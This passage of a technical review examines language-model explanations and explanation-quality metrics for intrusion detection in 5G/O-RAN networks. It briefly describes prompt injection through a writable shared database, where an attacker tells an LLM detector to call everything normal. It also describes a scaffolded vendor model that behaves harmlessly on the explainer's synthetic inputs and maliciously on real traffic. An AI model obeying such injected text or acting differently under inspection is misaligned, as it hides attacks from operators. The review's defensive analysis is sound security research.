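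The researchers scored the texts only for readability. Asking the language models to reason first made most of the texts easier to read, but readability formulas don't measure whether a text is accurate.

An engineer could learn most of what the text contains from the table above. A program could also put the values into a fixed sentence, such as "uplink bitrate 0.43, normal average 0.08", without the risk of calling a high value low. The language model adds an interpretation (a possible upload) and advice, which may help staff who don't know the KPMs. But the texts would take time to read. With 500 devices, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would produce about 4,300 false alarms a day, each with a plausible explanation.

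### Naming the attack

A language model can add more when the detector can only flag something as unusual. In *6G-XSec*, Wen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained two detectors, an autoencoder and a model that predicts the next message in a sequence, on the normal messages that phones and base stations exchange while connecting. They ran the system on a near-real-time RIC in a test network.

Both detectors flagged every attack sequence from five types of attack they had not trained on. They also flagged 6.8% and 8.9% of normal sequences, partly because of ordinary retransmissions.

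A second xApp prompts a language model to judge whether the flagged messages are anomalous, explain why, and list the three most likely attacks. It does not use SHAP or LIME, so the answer is a second assessment of the traffic and does not explain the detector's output. The team tried five language models and checked the answers by hand.

| Attack | Language models that were right, of 5 |
|---|---|
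| Signalling storm | 3 |
| Reuse of another phone's temporary identity to disconnect it | 2 |
| Tricking a phone into revealing its identity, uplink version | 1 |
| Tricking a phone into revealing its identity, downlink version | 4 |
| Switching off encryption and integrity checks | 4 |

ChatGPT-4o did best, with four of the five attacks right. Across all the models, 11 of 25 answers about real attacks were wrong, so an operator who trusted the text over the detector could have dismissed or misread a real alarm. All five models correctly recognised two normal sequences, so they might help filter out false alarms, but two sequences are too few to tell. Wen and colleagues warn that language models can make things up, and want a person to decide when the language model and the detector disagree.

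Members of the same team later tried to reduce such errors by restricting what the language model may do. *MobiLLM* (Wen, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to match each incident to an entry in MITRE FiGHT, a public catalogue of attacks on 5G networks and their countermeasures. The model then plans a response using functions that engineers wrote in advance, and a person approves any change to the network.

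In five runs on each of ten recorded incidents, the right entry ranked in the top three 94% of the time and first 72% of the time (the results for the individual incidents average 70%). The system called the correct function in only 64% of cases.

A plausible but wrong answer can be dangerous. In one case, an attacker altered a message to make a phone reveal its permanent identity, and the system recommended enforcing integrity protection, which detects altered messages. This would not have stopped the attack, which takes place before the phone and the network switch that protection on. An engineer would need to know the order of the connection steps to spot the mistake, and an operator that relies on generated text may not have such an engineer on duty.

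### Look-alike letters in the shared database

The language models described so far write about network attacks that a detector has already flagged. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model as the detector, against a malicious xApp that can write to the shared database. The xApp replaces letters in the stored messages with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as a Latin "C" with a Cyrillic "С", so a word that looks unchanged to a person no longer matches the original in software.

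The team ran the autoencoder from the 6G-XSec study on 1,016 messages, including 20 that belonged to attacks and 5 with altered letters. The autoencoder crashed at the first altered message. The language model Llama-3.1-8B processed all the messages, taking 0.03 to 0.07 seconds for each, depending on how many earlier messages it also received.

The language model detected attacks poorly, with F1 scores between 0.087 and 0.319, whereas the autoencoder had mostly scored above 0.75 on unaltered messages. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Even if the language model caught all 20 attack messages, a score of 0.319 would mean about 85 false alarms. The published scores do not cover the five altered messages separately.

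A program can prevent the crash without a language model by comparing each message name with those defined in the 5G standards and raising an alarm if it isn't among them. A Cyrillic letter in a standard message name is strong evidence of tampering. Dayaratne and colleagues consider having the program handle the error instead of crashing, but object that the autoencoder might then skip the message. That would matter only if the program did not report the message as suspicious.

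The design also creates a new weakness. An attacker who can write to the database can also change the language model's prompt, and could insert an instruction to classify everything as normal, an attack known as prompt injection. The study tested altered letters but not inserted instructions, and the MobiLLM paper also leaves protection against such attacks to future work.

A language model that takes 0.07 seconds to check a message can check about 14 a second if it handles them one at a time. The signalling storm in the Ericsson experiments sent 132 requests a second, so the queue would grow as soon as the attack began.

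### When the attacked system is a model

Two studies used language models to investigate tampering with a machine learning model or its data. Karbalaee Motalleb, Benzaïd and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Secure Intelligent O-RAN Architecture*, simulated xApps that decide whether to admit service requests when memory is scarce. They trained four versions, and the system picked one at random for each request, so an attacker who had corrupted one version wouldn't know when it would be used.

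The attack reduced the admission rate by 21.5% under this arrangement, compared with 91% for a single model. The smaller drop is about what one would expect from sending a quarter of the requests to the corrupted model, since a quarter of 91% is 23%.

The team then gave GPT-4 the admission rates of the four models over time. Three averaged about 60%, and the fourth about 15%. GPT-4 ran Isolation Forest, a standard algorithm that finds values that are easy to separate from the rest. The algorithm flagged the fourth model. GPT-4's text reported the lower average and smaller variation, and recommended checking the logs and configuration. It left open whether the cause was a "poisoning attack or any error in the system".

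Leaving the cause open was correct, because the admission rates alone can't identify it. But the statistical test had already found the suspicious model, and a rule that flags any model admitting less than half as many requests as the others would have found it too. GPT-4 added a readable summary and some generic advice. The study covers one large deviation and no false alarms, so it is unclear how the method would handle a model that admitted 55% instead of 60%. If an attacker falsified readings that all four models share, their rates could all fall together and none would stand out.

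In *Investigating cybersecurity incidents using large language models in latest-generation wireless networks*, Legashev and Zhigalov (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) six small language models to detect tampered records. The records came from an emulated network, where a separate model uses features such as distance, angle and received power to predict how much a signal weakens on its way to each user. The researchers altered the records with FGSM and turned each one into a sentence for the language models to train on. The models then classified 500 test records, half of them altered on average. The best, Gemma-7B, had an F1 score of 0.89. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary tree-based classifiers are more accurate and need less computation.

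The language model's explanations conflict, which weakens the remaining argument for using it, that it can explain its answers. It treats a much larger distance to the base station in the tampered data as a sign of manipulation in one answer, and a much smaller distance as a sign of manipulation in another. It also compared one clean record with one tampered record and concluded that the attack had more than doubled the distance. If the two records belonged to different users, the difference has nothing to do with the attack.

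The tampered records may have contained a simpler clue. According to the model's answers, the received power was "−0.00" watts in the tampered records and "0.00" in the clean ones. Received power can't be negative, so a minus sign would reveal the tampering without any machine learning.

### How often the accounts are wrong

*ExAI5G* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2026) gives the closest thing to an error rate for language-model explanations in 5G networks. Its intrusion detector classifies traffic as normal or as one of eight attacks. Four language models wrote explanations from the detector's output, a matching rule from a simplified copy of the detector, and the five features with the highest integrated-gradients scores. A program checked whether words such as "high" or "low" in each explanation matched the sign of the feature's attribution. The explanations scored between 0.91 and 0.99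 on this check over 20 test cases. Two security experts rated their faithfulness lower, at 3.3 to 4.1 out of 5.

The score is too favourable, because the prompt tells the language models to call a value "high" if its attribution is positive and "low" if it is negative. The sign of an attribution shows which way the reading pushed the output, not whether the reading is large. For one normal connection, three of the four models described a time of 519 seconds as low because its attribution was negative. The fourth called it high, which the check would count as a mistake.

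The texts also misstate whether a value counts for or against a classification. One model's text described a value as strongly supporting the attack classification "due to its negative attribution", although a negative attribution counts against that classification. Sheikhi and colleagues present this text as an example of a good explanation.

An accurate text can also mislead if the detector has learned something irrelevant. The most important feature in this detector was the time since the recording began. If the researchers launched an attack at a certain point in the recording, the detector could easily recognise it by that time, but a real attacker can strike at any moment. All four language models described a high value of this feature, 812 seconds, as a key indicator of an attack, and none added a caveat. An engineer who saw only the feature's name might have been more suspicious.

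There is evidence from outside networks on why such errors occur. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) asked language models that classify financial records which way each feature pushed their answers. The models' accounts often contradicted their SHAP values. For one model, asking for reasons raised the agreement from 50%, which is what guessing would give, to only 57%. The suggested cause is that the models rely on what a feature's name implies, not on how the feature behaves in the data. This could also explain the denial-of-service text, since people expect a flood of traffic to reduce downlink activity.

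In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models turn SHAP values into text explaining decisions on credit, education and employment. They too found plausible but false statements, which certain feature values triggered. If this carries over to networks, errors would be concentrated in alarms where a reading contradicts what people expect, and an attacker who falsifies readings can create such cases.

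Software can catch some of these errors before anyone reads the text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from a generated text and compares them with the SHAP table. The checker then sends the mismatches back as corrections. In the denial-of-service example, such a check should reveal that the coding scheme had pushed the detector towards "normal".

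However, the checker treats the SHAP table as correct. In the earlier storm example, an attacker changed two readings so that their attributions swapped but the score stayed the same. A language model would write a convincing explanation based on the wrong reading, and the checker would approve it. A vendor's scaffolded model would also pass, with fluent, harmless-looking reasons. The operator would do better to keep the raw readings and scores next to the text.

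### Results from older language models

Companies have since replaced nearly all the language models in these network studies with stronger ones. The 6G-XSec team used models from 2024, and ExAI5G, although published in April 2026, used small models released in 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are not a guide to how current models would perform. Newer models would probably name attacks more reliably and make fewer mistakes reading tables. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five models, including some from late 2025 and 2026, and found that a more faithful model removed the differences in accuracy between social groups.

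Neither of the two 2026 studies that measured errors repeats the open-network experiments with current language models. Repeating them would take little work because the 6G-XSec and MobiLLM teams have published their recordings, though some new recordings would be needed, since recent models may have been trained on the published ones. A stronger language model would still lack information missing from the prompt, such as whether a reading is genuine or how often the detector is wrong.

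## Computed measures of explanation quality

Software that checks a generated text against the attribution scores does not test whether the scores are correct. Researchers have measures of the scores' quality, most of which rerun the model on changed inputs and compare the outputs. An operator could compute these measures automatically for every xApp, without human judges.

### Removing or keeping the named features

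Most of these measures concern fidelity, or how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of a storm, and let *R* be the set of features that the explanation names. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give two common measures:

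comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R*)

If an explanation identifies the features that matter, removing them should lower the model's score a lot, and keeping only those features should hardly change it. A good explanation therefore has high comprehensiveness (the drop in score when the features are removed) and low sufficiency (the drop when only those features are kept).

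Log-odds compares the two probabilities as a ratio. The tester sets the top *p*% of features to zero in each of *L* inputs and computes

log-odds = (1/*L*) Σ log [ Pr(*ŷ* | *x*ᵢ without the top features) / Pr(*ŷ* | *x*ᵢ) ]

where *ŷ* is the model's original answer. Lower is better. The signs need care when comparing papers. Brik and colleagues print log-odds with an extra minus sign and comprehensiveness with its terms swapped, so by their own reading rules a good explanation would get a bad score on both.

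The explainer that Basaran and Dressler run on the radio's GPU computes a simpler score:

Φ = 1 − |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with only the top *k* features)| / |*f*(*x*)|

One measure of explanation quality keeps the top *k* features by attribution and sets the rest to zero, with *k* chosen so that the top features cover, for example, 80% of the total attribution. A score near 1 means that the top features almost reproduce the model's output.

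The storm detector from earlier shows why fidelity and sparsity have to be measured separately. It scores 0.9 with both readings, 0.5 with only A, 0.3 with only B, and 0.1 with neither.

| Readings named | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Log-odds | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.8 | −2.20 | 1 |
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1.10 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.59 | 0.33 |

An explanation that names only B is as short as possible, so it gets the best sparsity score. But B alone reproduces only a third of the output, and this explanation ranks last on all four fidelity measures. The explanation that names only A gets the same sparsity score.

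Φ divides by the detector's output, which is a weakness when an attack lowers that output. After the attacker alters B, the detector outputs 0.1. If the explainer names A as the top reading, and the detector outputs 0.5 from A alone, Φ is 1 − 0.4/0.1 = −3. Φ becomes more extreme as the suppressed score gets smaller, so an average over many inputs could depend mostly on a few near-zero outputs.

### Infidelity and robustness

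Infidelity tests the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. The tester changes the input by a random amount *I* and checks whether the attributions *φ* predict the change in the score:

infidelity = E[ ( *φ* · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)] )² ]

Here E is the average over the random changes, and a lower infidelity is better. Suppose the tester removes A, B or both from the storm detector, each a third of the time, and the score falls by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. The SHAP values of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B predict falls of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, so the infidelity is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0)/3, or about 0.007. An explanation that assigns 0.3 to B and 0 to A has an infidelity of about 0.207.

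SHAP does not achieve the lowest possible infidelity here. Attributions of 0.53 and 0.33 would lower it to 0.004, and attributions of 0.6 and 0.4 would give zero infidelity if the tester removed only one reading at a time. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), which proposed the measure, shows that many existing methods minimise infidelity for some choice of changes. A method can therefore score best in a comparison because the tester happened to choose changes that favour it.

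Robustness measures how much the attributions move when the input changes slightly:

λ(*x*) = max ‖*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖

The maximum runs over all inputs *x*′ close to *x*, and lower is better. The number has no natural threshold. In the earlier example, where altered readings swapped the attributions of A and B, the attributions moved by 0.28 and the input by 1.12, a ratio of only 0.25.

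Robustness can also conflict with the aim of detecting attacks. An alarm triggered by unusual attributions works only if a small malicious change shifts them. An explainer that averages over many nearby inputs gets a better robustness score, but the averaging could hide this shift.

### SHAP and VoTE-XAI on three 5G datasets

The most detailed comparison on 5G data comes from Linköping University. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani published it in 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They compared SHAP, in its fast version for decision trees, with the logic-based method VoTE-XAI. They used three measures:

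- Sparsity is the number of features that an explanation names.
- Stability is how similar the explanations are for alarms about the same type of attack.
- Efficiency is the time needed to produce an explanation.

They trained a detector on each of three public datasets using XGBoost, a method for building tree ensembles. 5G-NIDD contains floods and port scans. MSA contains attacks on the signalling between phones and the network, such as forcing a phone onto an older, less secure connection. PFCP contains floods against the protocol that sets up data sessions in the core network. They explained 88, 80 and 100 correct alarms from the three datasets, split equally among the attack types in each dataset, and timed the methods on 1,200 alarms from each.

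| Dataset | Features | Named by SHAP | Named by VoTE-XAI | Time, SHAP | Time, VoTE-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 | 32 ms | 2 ms |
| MSA | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 | 34 ms | 1.7 ms |
| PFCP | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 | 30 ms | 1 ms |

According to the abstract of the 2025 version, VoTE-XAI needed 6 of the 92 features for an ICMP flood, in which the attacker sends many ping messages, while SHAP identified more than 20. The results section of the revised version gives only the ranges in the table, and this example falls within them.

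The difference in sparsity depends partly on how the team counted SHAP features. They included every feature with a positive value, however small, to avoid choosing an arbitrary threshold. If an operator showed only the five largest values, SHAP would look sparser than VoTE-XAI on most alarms. VoTE-XAI's list can't be shortened this way because removing any feature would break the guarantee.

The evidence for VoTE-XAI's speed advantage is stronger. With 478 features, it found one minimal explanation in 1.7 milliseconds, 20 times as fast as SHAP. At the speeds measured on 5G-NIDD, VoTE-XAI would explain a burst of 500 alarms in 1 second and SHAP in 16 seconds. Computing all minimal explanations is much slower. It took 0.5 to 9 seconds per alarm on 5G-NIDD and 0.6 to 1.8 seconds on PFCP, but on MSA it took about 17 hours for a single type of attack. The team therefore stopped each MSA search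 after an hour, so its stability results for that dataset are based on incomplete lists of explanations.

### How far the two methods disagree

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani found SHAP less stable than VoTE-XAI, but they measured stability differently for each method: how much a feature's value varied between alarms for SHAP, and how often a feature appeared for VoTE-XAI. In SYN floods, which consist of half-finished connection requests, the SHAP value for mean packet size ranged from 1.05 to 8.28. Because the value was always positive, the feature would count as perfectly stable by the VoTE-XAI measure. The evidence against SHAP is stronger on MSA, where some features got zero for one alarm and a clearly positive value for another alarm about the same attack.

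The methods also differed in which features they identified as important. Several features that appeared in more than 80% of VoTE-XAI's explanations had SHAP values at or near zero.

| Attack | Feature | Share of VoTE-XAI explanations | Mean SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan with SYN packets | Total bytes | 92% | about 0 |
| Slow-rate denial of service | Ping request | 92% | 0.24 |
| Duplication of session rules | Shortest gap between forward packets | 93% | 0.80 |
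| Duplication of session rules | Longest gap between packets | 34% | 0.0009 |

For the slow-rate attack, the revised paper gives the time-to-live of return packets a SHAP value of 0 in the text but 0.64 in the summary table, so the correct figure is uncertain.

On 5G-NIDD, VoTE-XAI's explanations included all of SHAP's top features, and often others that SHAP missed. However, this result compares SHAP's single list for each alarm with the hundreds of minimal explanations that VoTE-XAI can find for it. An operator who has time to read only one of those explanations may not see all of SHAP's top features.

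The published SHAP values start at 0, so the team probably counted negative values as zero, which may have discarded information. A feature that lowers the score slightly can still belong to a minimal explanation, because other values of that feature would have lowered it further.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani argue that VoTE-XAI's features fit the attacks better. For SYN floods and scans, for example, it named the timing of the connection handshake, which other researchers recognise as a warning sign. But in their tables, the handshake feature also appears in at least 72% of the explanations of UDP and ICMP floods, which involve no handshake. The ping-request feature appears in more than 90% of the explanations of two web attacks, but in at most about 10% of those of the ICMP flood, which consists of pings. This can happen because a guarantee sometimes has to rule out other attacks, so an engineer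 who took each named feature as a description of the attack would be misled.

Another problem affects both methods. The features Seq and Offset ranked near the top for most attacks in 5G-NIDD. The paper describes them as a sequence number and a fragmentation offset. In Argus, a common tool for recording network traffic, fields with these names hold the record's running number and its position in the file. If they mean the same here, the detector has partly learned when each attack took place, as the ExAI5G detector may have done. An explanation that names these features would still be faithful to the model and score well on stability.

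The team also examined all 37 false alarms on 5G-NIDD. Both methods explained them mainly by packet sizes and simple header values, without the handshake and path features that often appeared for real attacks. Engineers might use this difference to decide which alarms to check last, though nobody has tested such a rule on new traffic.

### Faithfulness as a service-level target

Network slicing researchers have made explanation quality part of model training. A slice's customer and the operator sign a service-level agreement, which might limit how often the slice can exceed its share of computing power. Roy, Chergui and Verikoukis (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Fair Federated Learning for Transparent 6G RAN Slicing*, expect faithfulness to become a measurable term of such agreements, alongside the usual KPMs.

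They had tried the idea a year earlier. Roy, Chergui and Verikoukis (2022), in *TEFL*, trained models to predict the processor load of three slices. They used federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and a server averages the resulting models, so the data never leave the site. The data were synthetic, made to resemble the hourly traffic of apps such as Netflix and WhatsApp. Besides the limits on load, each model had to reach a minimum "confidence" of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the slice. The team computed this score in four steps:

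1. Integrated gradients gives each feature an attribution.
2. A formula turns the attributions into probabilities, with higher ones for more important features.
3. The program sets each feature to zero with that probability.
4. The score is the share of predictions that stay within the agreed limits.

The models reached a confidence above 0.9 for all slices and broke the load limits about 1% of the time, as agreed. A high confidence score means that removing the supposedly important features rarely changed the decision. The score is therefore better understood as a measure of how stable the decision is than as a measure of faithfulness, which is how the team treats it. Under the comprehensiveness metric, the same result would count against the explanation. A model that always predicted an acceptable load, whatever its inputs, would get a perfect 1.

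Any predicted load also satisfies the formula as printed, which only requires the load to be above the lower limit *or* below the upper one. The same is true of the smoothed version given for training, so the requirement would never have influenced the model. But the reported scores vary, so the software presumably used a different formula.

Two more papers also used such scores in training. *Towards Bridging the FL Performance-Explainability Trade-Off* (2023) again used the confidence score, in a model that allocates processing power. *Joint Explainability and Sensitivity-Aware Federated Deep Learning for Transparent 6G RAN Slicing* (2023) required log-odds of at most −0.01. This target is weak because masking the top features only has to lower the predicted probability by about 1%.

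In their 2023 paper on fairness, Roy and colleagues predicted dropped traffic from the number of resource blocks, the delay and the channel quality, using data from an O-RAN simulation of 50 base stations in Milan. Comprehensiveness rose by more than 50% compared with other training methods, but the team measured it by removing the features with the lowest attributions instead of the highest. They took the resulting change in the output as a sign that these features were decisive and the explanation complete. If the lowest-ranked features are decisive, the ranking is wrong, so the higher score is evidence against the explanations. Their training method was also meant to make the lowest-ranked feature irrelevant to the output, which should have lowered this score.

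Others used the measures only to check finished explanations. In *Resource Reservation in Sliced Networks*, Barnard, Macaluso and colleagues (2022) used real-world data to build a model that reserves capacity for a slice a short time ahead. They explained the model's individual decisions and general behaviour, and used the explanations to look for faults during development. The paper reports checking faithfulness with "an extensive range of XAI metrics". As Roy and colleagues point out, the study explained the model only with SHAP, so its scores can't show whether another explainer would have done better.

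### Comparisons of explainers

Brik and colleagues compared five attribution methods on a model that predicts how much processing power a virtual base station will use. After 100 rounds of training, SHAP took 2.2 seconds and the other four methods took between 0.08 and 0.12 seconds. The confidence scores, calculated as in the slicing studies, were all between 0.86 and 0.90.

They also measured ambiguity, which is low when an explanation concentrates on a few features:

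ambiguity = −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ

πᵢ is the probability that the formula in step 2 assigns to feature *i*. SHAP scored 1.6092, three other methods scored almost the same, and saliency, which uses plain gradients, scored 1.48. If the model had five inputs, the highest possible score was 1.6094, so SHAP seems to have spread the importance almost evenly across them.

The scores could also come from the formula. It uses exponentials, which are all close to 1 when the attributions are small, so an explanation that gave one feature a weight of 0.05 and the other four a weight of zero would also score 1.6092. The confidence score depends on the same probabilities. If they are nearly equal, the program removes features almost at random, whatever the explanation. This may be why Roy and colleagues got almost the same confidence with every explainer they tried, which they took as a sign of reliability.

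In 2025, Basaran and Dressler compared their combination of attention and integrated gradients with SHAP and with attention alone. They treated each explanation as a simple linear model *g* and measured how well it imitated the throughput predictor *f* on inputs close to the current one:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*f* − *g*)² / Σ(*f* − *f̄*)²

Here *f̄* is the average of the predictor's outputs, and a score of 1 means perfect imitation. The combination scored higher than SHAP in 99% of time windows, with a median lead of 0.41, and higher than attention in 93%, with a median lead of 0.17. These figures suggest that attention imitated the predictor better than SHAP, but the paper's text describes attention as the worst of the three, with scores below 0.4 against 0.4 to 0.7 for SHAP. The combination scores highest in both accounts, but it is unclear from the paper which of the other two an operator should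 prefer. SHAP was also at a disadvantage because it used only 16 samples.

### What a good score leaves out

Removing a feature usually creates an input that the network never produces. Basaran and Dressler set the less important readings to zero. If their readings are in the usual units, a zero for received power means 0 dBm, which is far stronger than any phone would measure. In Roy and colleagues' traffic-drop model, a delay of zero is impossible. Models aren't trained on such inputs, so a large change in output may show only that the input was strange. Replacing removed features with typical values helps, but it can still produce impossible combinations, as SHAP's marginal approach does.

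Another approach is to retrain the model without the feature and measure how much worse it performs. This keeps the inputs realistic, but the result applies to the new model instead of the one in use, and an operator can't retrain a vendor's closed xApp. VoTE-XAI doesn't remove features, but it also has a problem with unrealistic inputs. Its guarantee covers every combination of values, including impossible ones, so its explanation may include a feature that is needed only to rule out a case that never occurs.

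A dishonest vendor could supply a scaffolded model, which uses a malicious model on real network data and a harmless one on the unrealistic synthetic inputs that SHAP generates. SHAP would then describe the harmless model. A fidelity measure that tests this explanation mostly on synthetic inputs could give it a good score, even though the network runs on the malicious model.

The measures can also contradict each other. Suppose a detector computes its score as 0.1 + 0.7 × max(*a*, *b*) + 0.1*c*, where *a* is the bitrate, *b* the coding scheme and *c* the error rate, all equal to 1. The bitrate and coding scheme carry the same information, as correlated KPMs often do.

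| Reading named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bitrate | 0.1 | 0 |
| Error rate | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The bitrate scores much better than the error rate on sufficiency, because on its own it nearly reproduces the output, but worse on comprehensiveness, because the coding scheme makes up for a missing bitrate. Neither ranking is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

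They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that the user has to choose which inputs to compare, which change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The intended use should justify these choices. Their example is the notice US lenders must send to rejected applicants. An operator looking for a falsified reading would mainly want to compare the suspicious input with the same input after one reading is restored. None of the standard measures makes this comparison.

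### A test with known tampering

None of these measures tests whether the explanation names the reading that the attacker changed. An attribution can be perfectly faithful to the model and still point to a reading the attacker did not change. In the attacked storm detector, A gets +0.25 and B gets −0.25, so the two are equal in size. An operator who lists only the readings that raised the score, as the Linköping team did for alarms, would see A but not B, the reading the attacker altered.

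A direct test would tamper with the data on purpose:

1. Take inputs that the xApp classifies correctly, and keep the xApp unchanged.
2. Alter one or a few chosen KPMs until the output is wrong, and record which ones.
3. Run the explainer on the altered input without this record, and rank the readings.
4. Count how often an altered reading comes first, and how many of the altered readings are among the top few.

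Two formulas that Brik and colleagues list could provide the scores. They were designed to compare an explanation with the features that a simple, transparent model is known to use, but *T* could instead be the set of altered readings. *E* is the set of readings that the explanation names:

recall = |*T* ∩ *E*| / |*T*|

precision = |*T* ∩ *E*| / |*E*|

If an attacker alters 3 of the interference classifier's 60 inputs and the explainer names 5 inputs, including 2 of the altered ones, recall is 0.67 and precision is 0.4. Naming 5 inputs at random would give an average recall of 0.08.

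The test should include two baselines that need less computation. One picks the raw reading that is furthest from its usual value. The other applies the replacement check described earlier to each reading in turn and picks the one whose replacement changes the output most in the expected direction. In the storm example, it correctly picks B. An explainer is worth using to find a false reading only if it beats both baselines.

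None of the network experiments described so far scored explainers in this way. Outside networks, Kumar and Kasyap measured the attribution given to a known backdoor trigger. *EnsembleSHAP* guarantees that some altered features will rank near the top, but only for a special type of model and when few features are altered.

The network laboratories already have most of what the test requires. Chiejina and colleagues have a malicious xApp that rewrites stored KPMs and a classifier that it fools. They would need to restrict the attack to chosen KPMs, because the usual gradient methods change every KPM slightly, leaving no single false reading to find. For attacks that change every KPM, a tester could instead restore each reading to its true value, measure how far the output moves back, and compare that ranking with the explainer's. About 100 altered inputs per KPM would give a rough answer.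 If an explainer ranked the altered reading first in 80 of 100 trials, its true rate would probably lie between about 71% and 87%.

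## Studies with people, industry reports and standards

A test with known tampering can show whether an explainer identifies the altered measurement, but not whether the explanation helps an engineer make better decisions. Studies with people can measure that, but many only record whether participants find an explanation useful or trustworthy. Those ratings are weaker evidence because people can like an explanation that misleads them.

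### SHAP in plain language for optical networks

Two studies led by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden concern optical networks, which carry data as light through fibre. Before an engineer sets up a new light signal on a route, a model predicts how many of the signal's bits will arrive damaged. SHAP then scores how much each feature, such as the number of fibre sections on the route, contributed to the prediction. A language model turns the scores into text for engineers who are not AI specialists.

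*Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2025) compares two prompts for the language model DeepSeek-R1. One contained only the SHAP values of 12 features, and the other also contained interaction values, which measure how much two features together change the output beyond their separate effects. Two senior researchers with experience of explainable AI in optical networks rated 40 texts from each prompt, without knowing which prompt had produced which text.

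| Measure | SHAP values only | With interaction values |
|---|---|---|
| Text matches the SHAP scores | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Text covers the most important points | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Usefulness, from 0 to 5 | 3.77 | 4.38 |

Accuracy improved by only one rating out of 80. Two people rated 40 texts per prompt, so the percentages in the first row correspond to 77 and 78 ratings of "correct". Those in the second row correspond to 71 and 76 ratings. Rezaei and colleagues report a 12.2% gain in usefulness, which is a gain of 0.61 points divided by the five points of the scale.

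The agreement between the raters is also weak evidence that their ratings are reliable. They agreed on 93% and 95% of the texts, but only because they marked nearly all of them as correct. The published figures imply that whenever one rater marked a text as wrong, the other marked it as right. Either the language model made almost no mistakes, or the experts did not reliably notice them.

A "correct" text only has to match the SHAP scores, so it could describe the model perfectly even when the prediction is well off. The prediction model had an average error of 0.0001, compared with a bit error rate of 0.00024 in the paper's example.

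*Human-Grounded Evaluation of Large Language Models for Optical Network Automation* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, presents HuGLEN, a method meant to reduce the work for experts. Four experts first rated 40 texts from one language model on the same three measures. Eight language models, including the one that wrote the texts, then rated the same 40. Prometheus-7B agreed best with the experts, so it became the judge and scored 100 texts from each candidate model. Most candidates scored almost perfectly on accuracy and coverage and differed mainly in usefulness. In a ranking that weighted quality at 70% and small size at 30%, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 came first, with about 78 out of 100.

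The experts rated texts from DeepSeek-R1 only, so nobody checked whether the judge also agrees with people about the other models' texts. Neither study measured whether engineers accepted or rejected routes more accurately after reading an explanation.

### How far the optical results carry over

The blind rating procedure would work just as well for radio networks. The main finding, that a capable language model can restate a table of 12 scores with few visible errors, would also apply. However, the radio examples described earlier were harder. The prompt for denial-of-service alarms contained 42 readings, and the language model misread some of them.

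The inputs also differ. An engineer knows the length of a fibre route in advance and expects a longer one to cause more errors, so a strange explanation is easy to spot. KPMs are noisy and change quickly, and an attacker may have altered them. The optical studies had no attacker. They are therefore better evidence about explanations of an rApp's planning decisions, which an engineer has minutes to read, than about explanations of alarms about a model under attack.

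### Analysts who received a wrong all-clear

Analysts in a security operations centre check a company's alarms and decide which ones need a response. An operator's staff would do similar work with alarms from a RIC.

In the largest experiment, Microsoft tested its own product. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 professional analysts to sort 25 reported emails each into malicious and harmless ones. An AI agent had already judged the emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts with a short reason for each, a control group worked without the agent, and a third group received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent was involved.

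The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one harmless email with a false alarm and one malicious email with a false all-clear. The reason given for each false all-clear came from a similar harmless email, so it sounded plausible.

| Email and the agent's verdict | What the table counts | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Analyst called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
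| Harmless, correctly cleared | Analyst called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Analyst called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Analyst called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly reported no attack and gave a reason, analysts missed the attack 2.7 times as often as those without the agent. For false alarms, the groups differed by 6 percentage points, which could be chance. But the groups were small, and the data fit a true difference anywhere from about −13 to +25 points, so the trial does not show that analysts resist false alarms.

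Bono concludes that analysts do not simply approve the agent's verdicts that an email is malicious, and recommends that they stop reviewing the emails it clears. This makes sense for email, where most reports are harmless, but it would be dangerous for an interference classifier, because an evasion attack is meant to produce a false all-clear.

Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. About 83% of the gain came from taking the cleared emails out of the queue, and 17% from the verdicts and reasons. The share from verdicts and reasons ranged from 13% to 22% in scenarios with more malicious emails or a less accurate agent. No analyst saw a verdict without its reason, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict.

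### Fewer features, better decisions

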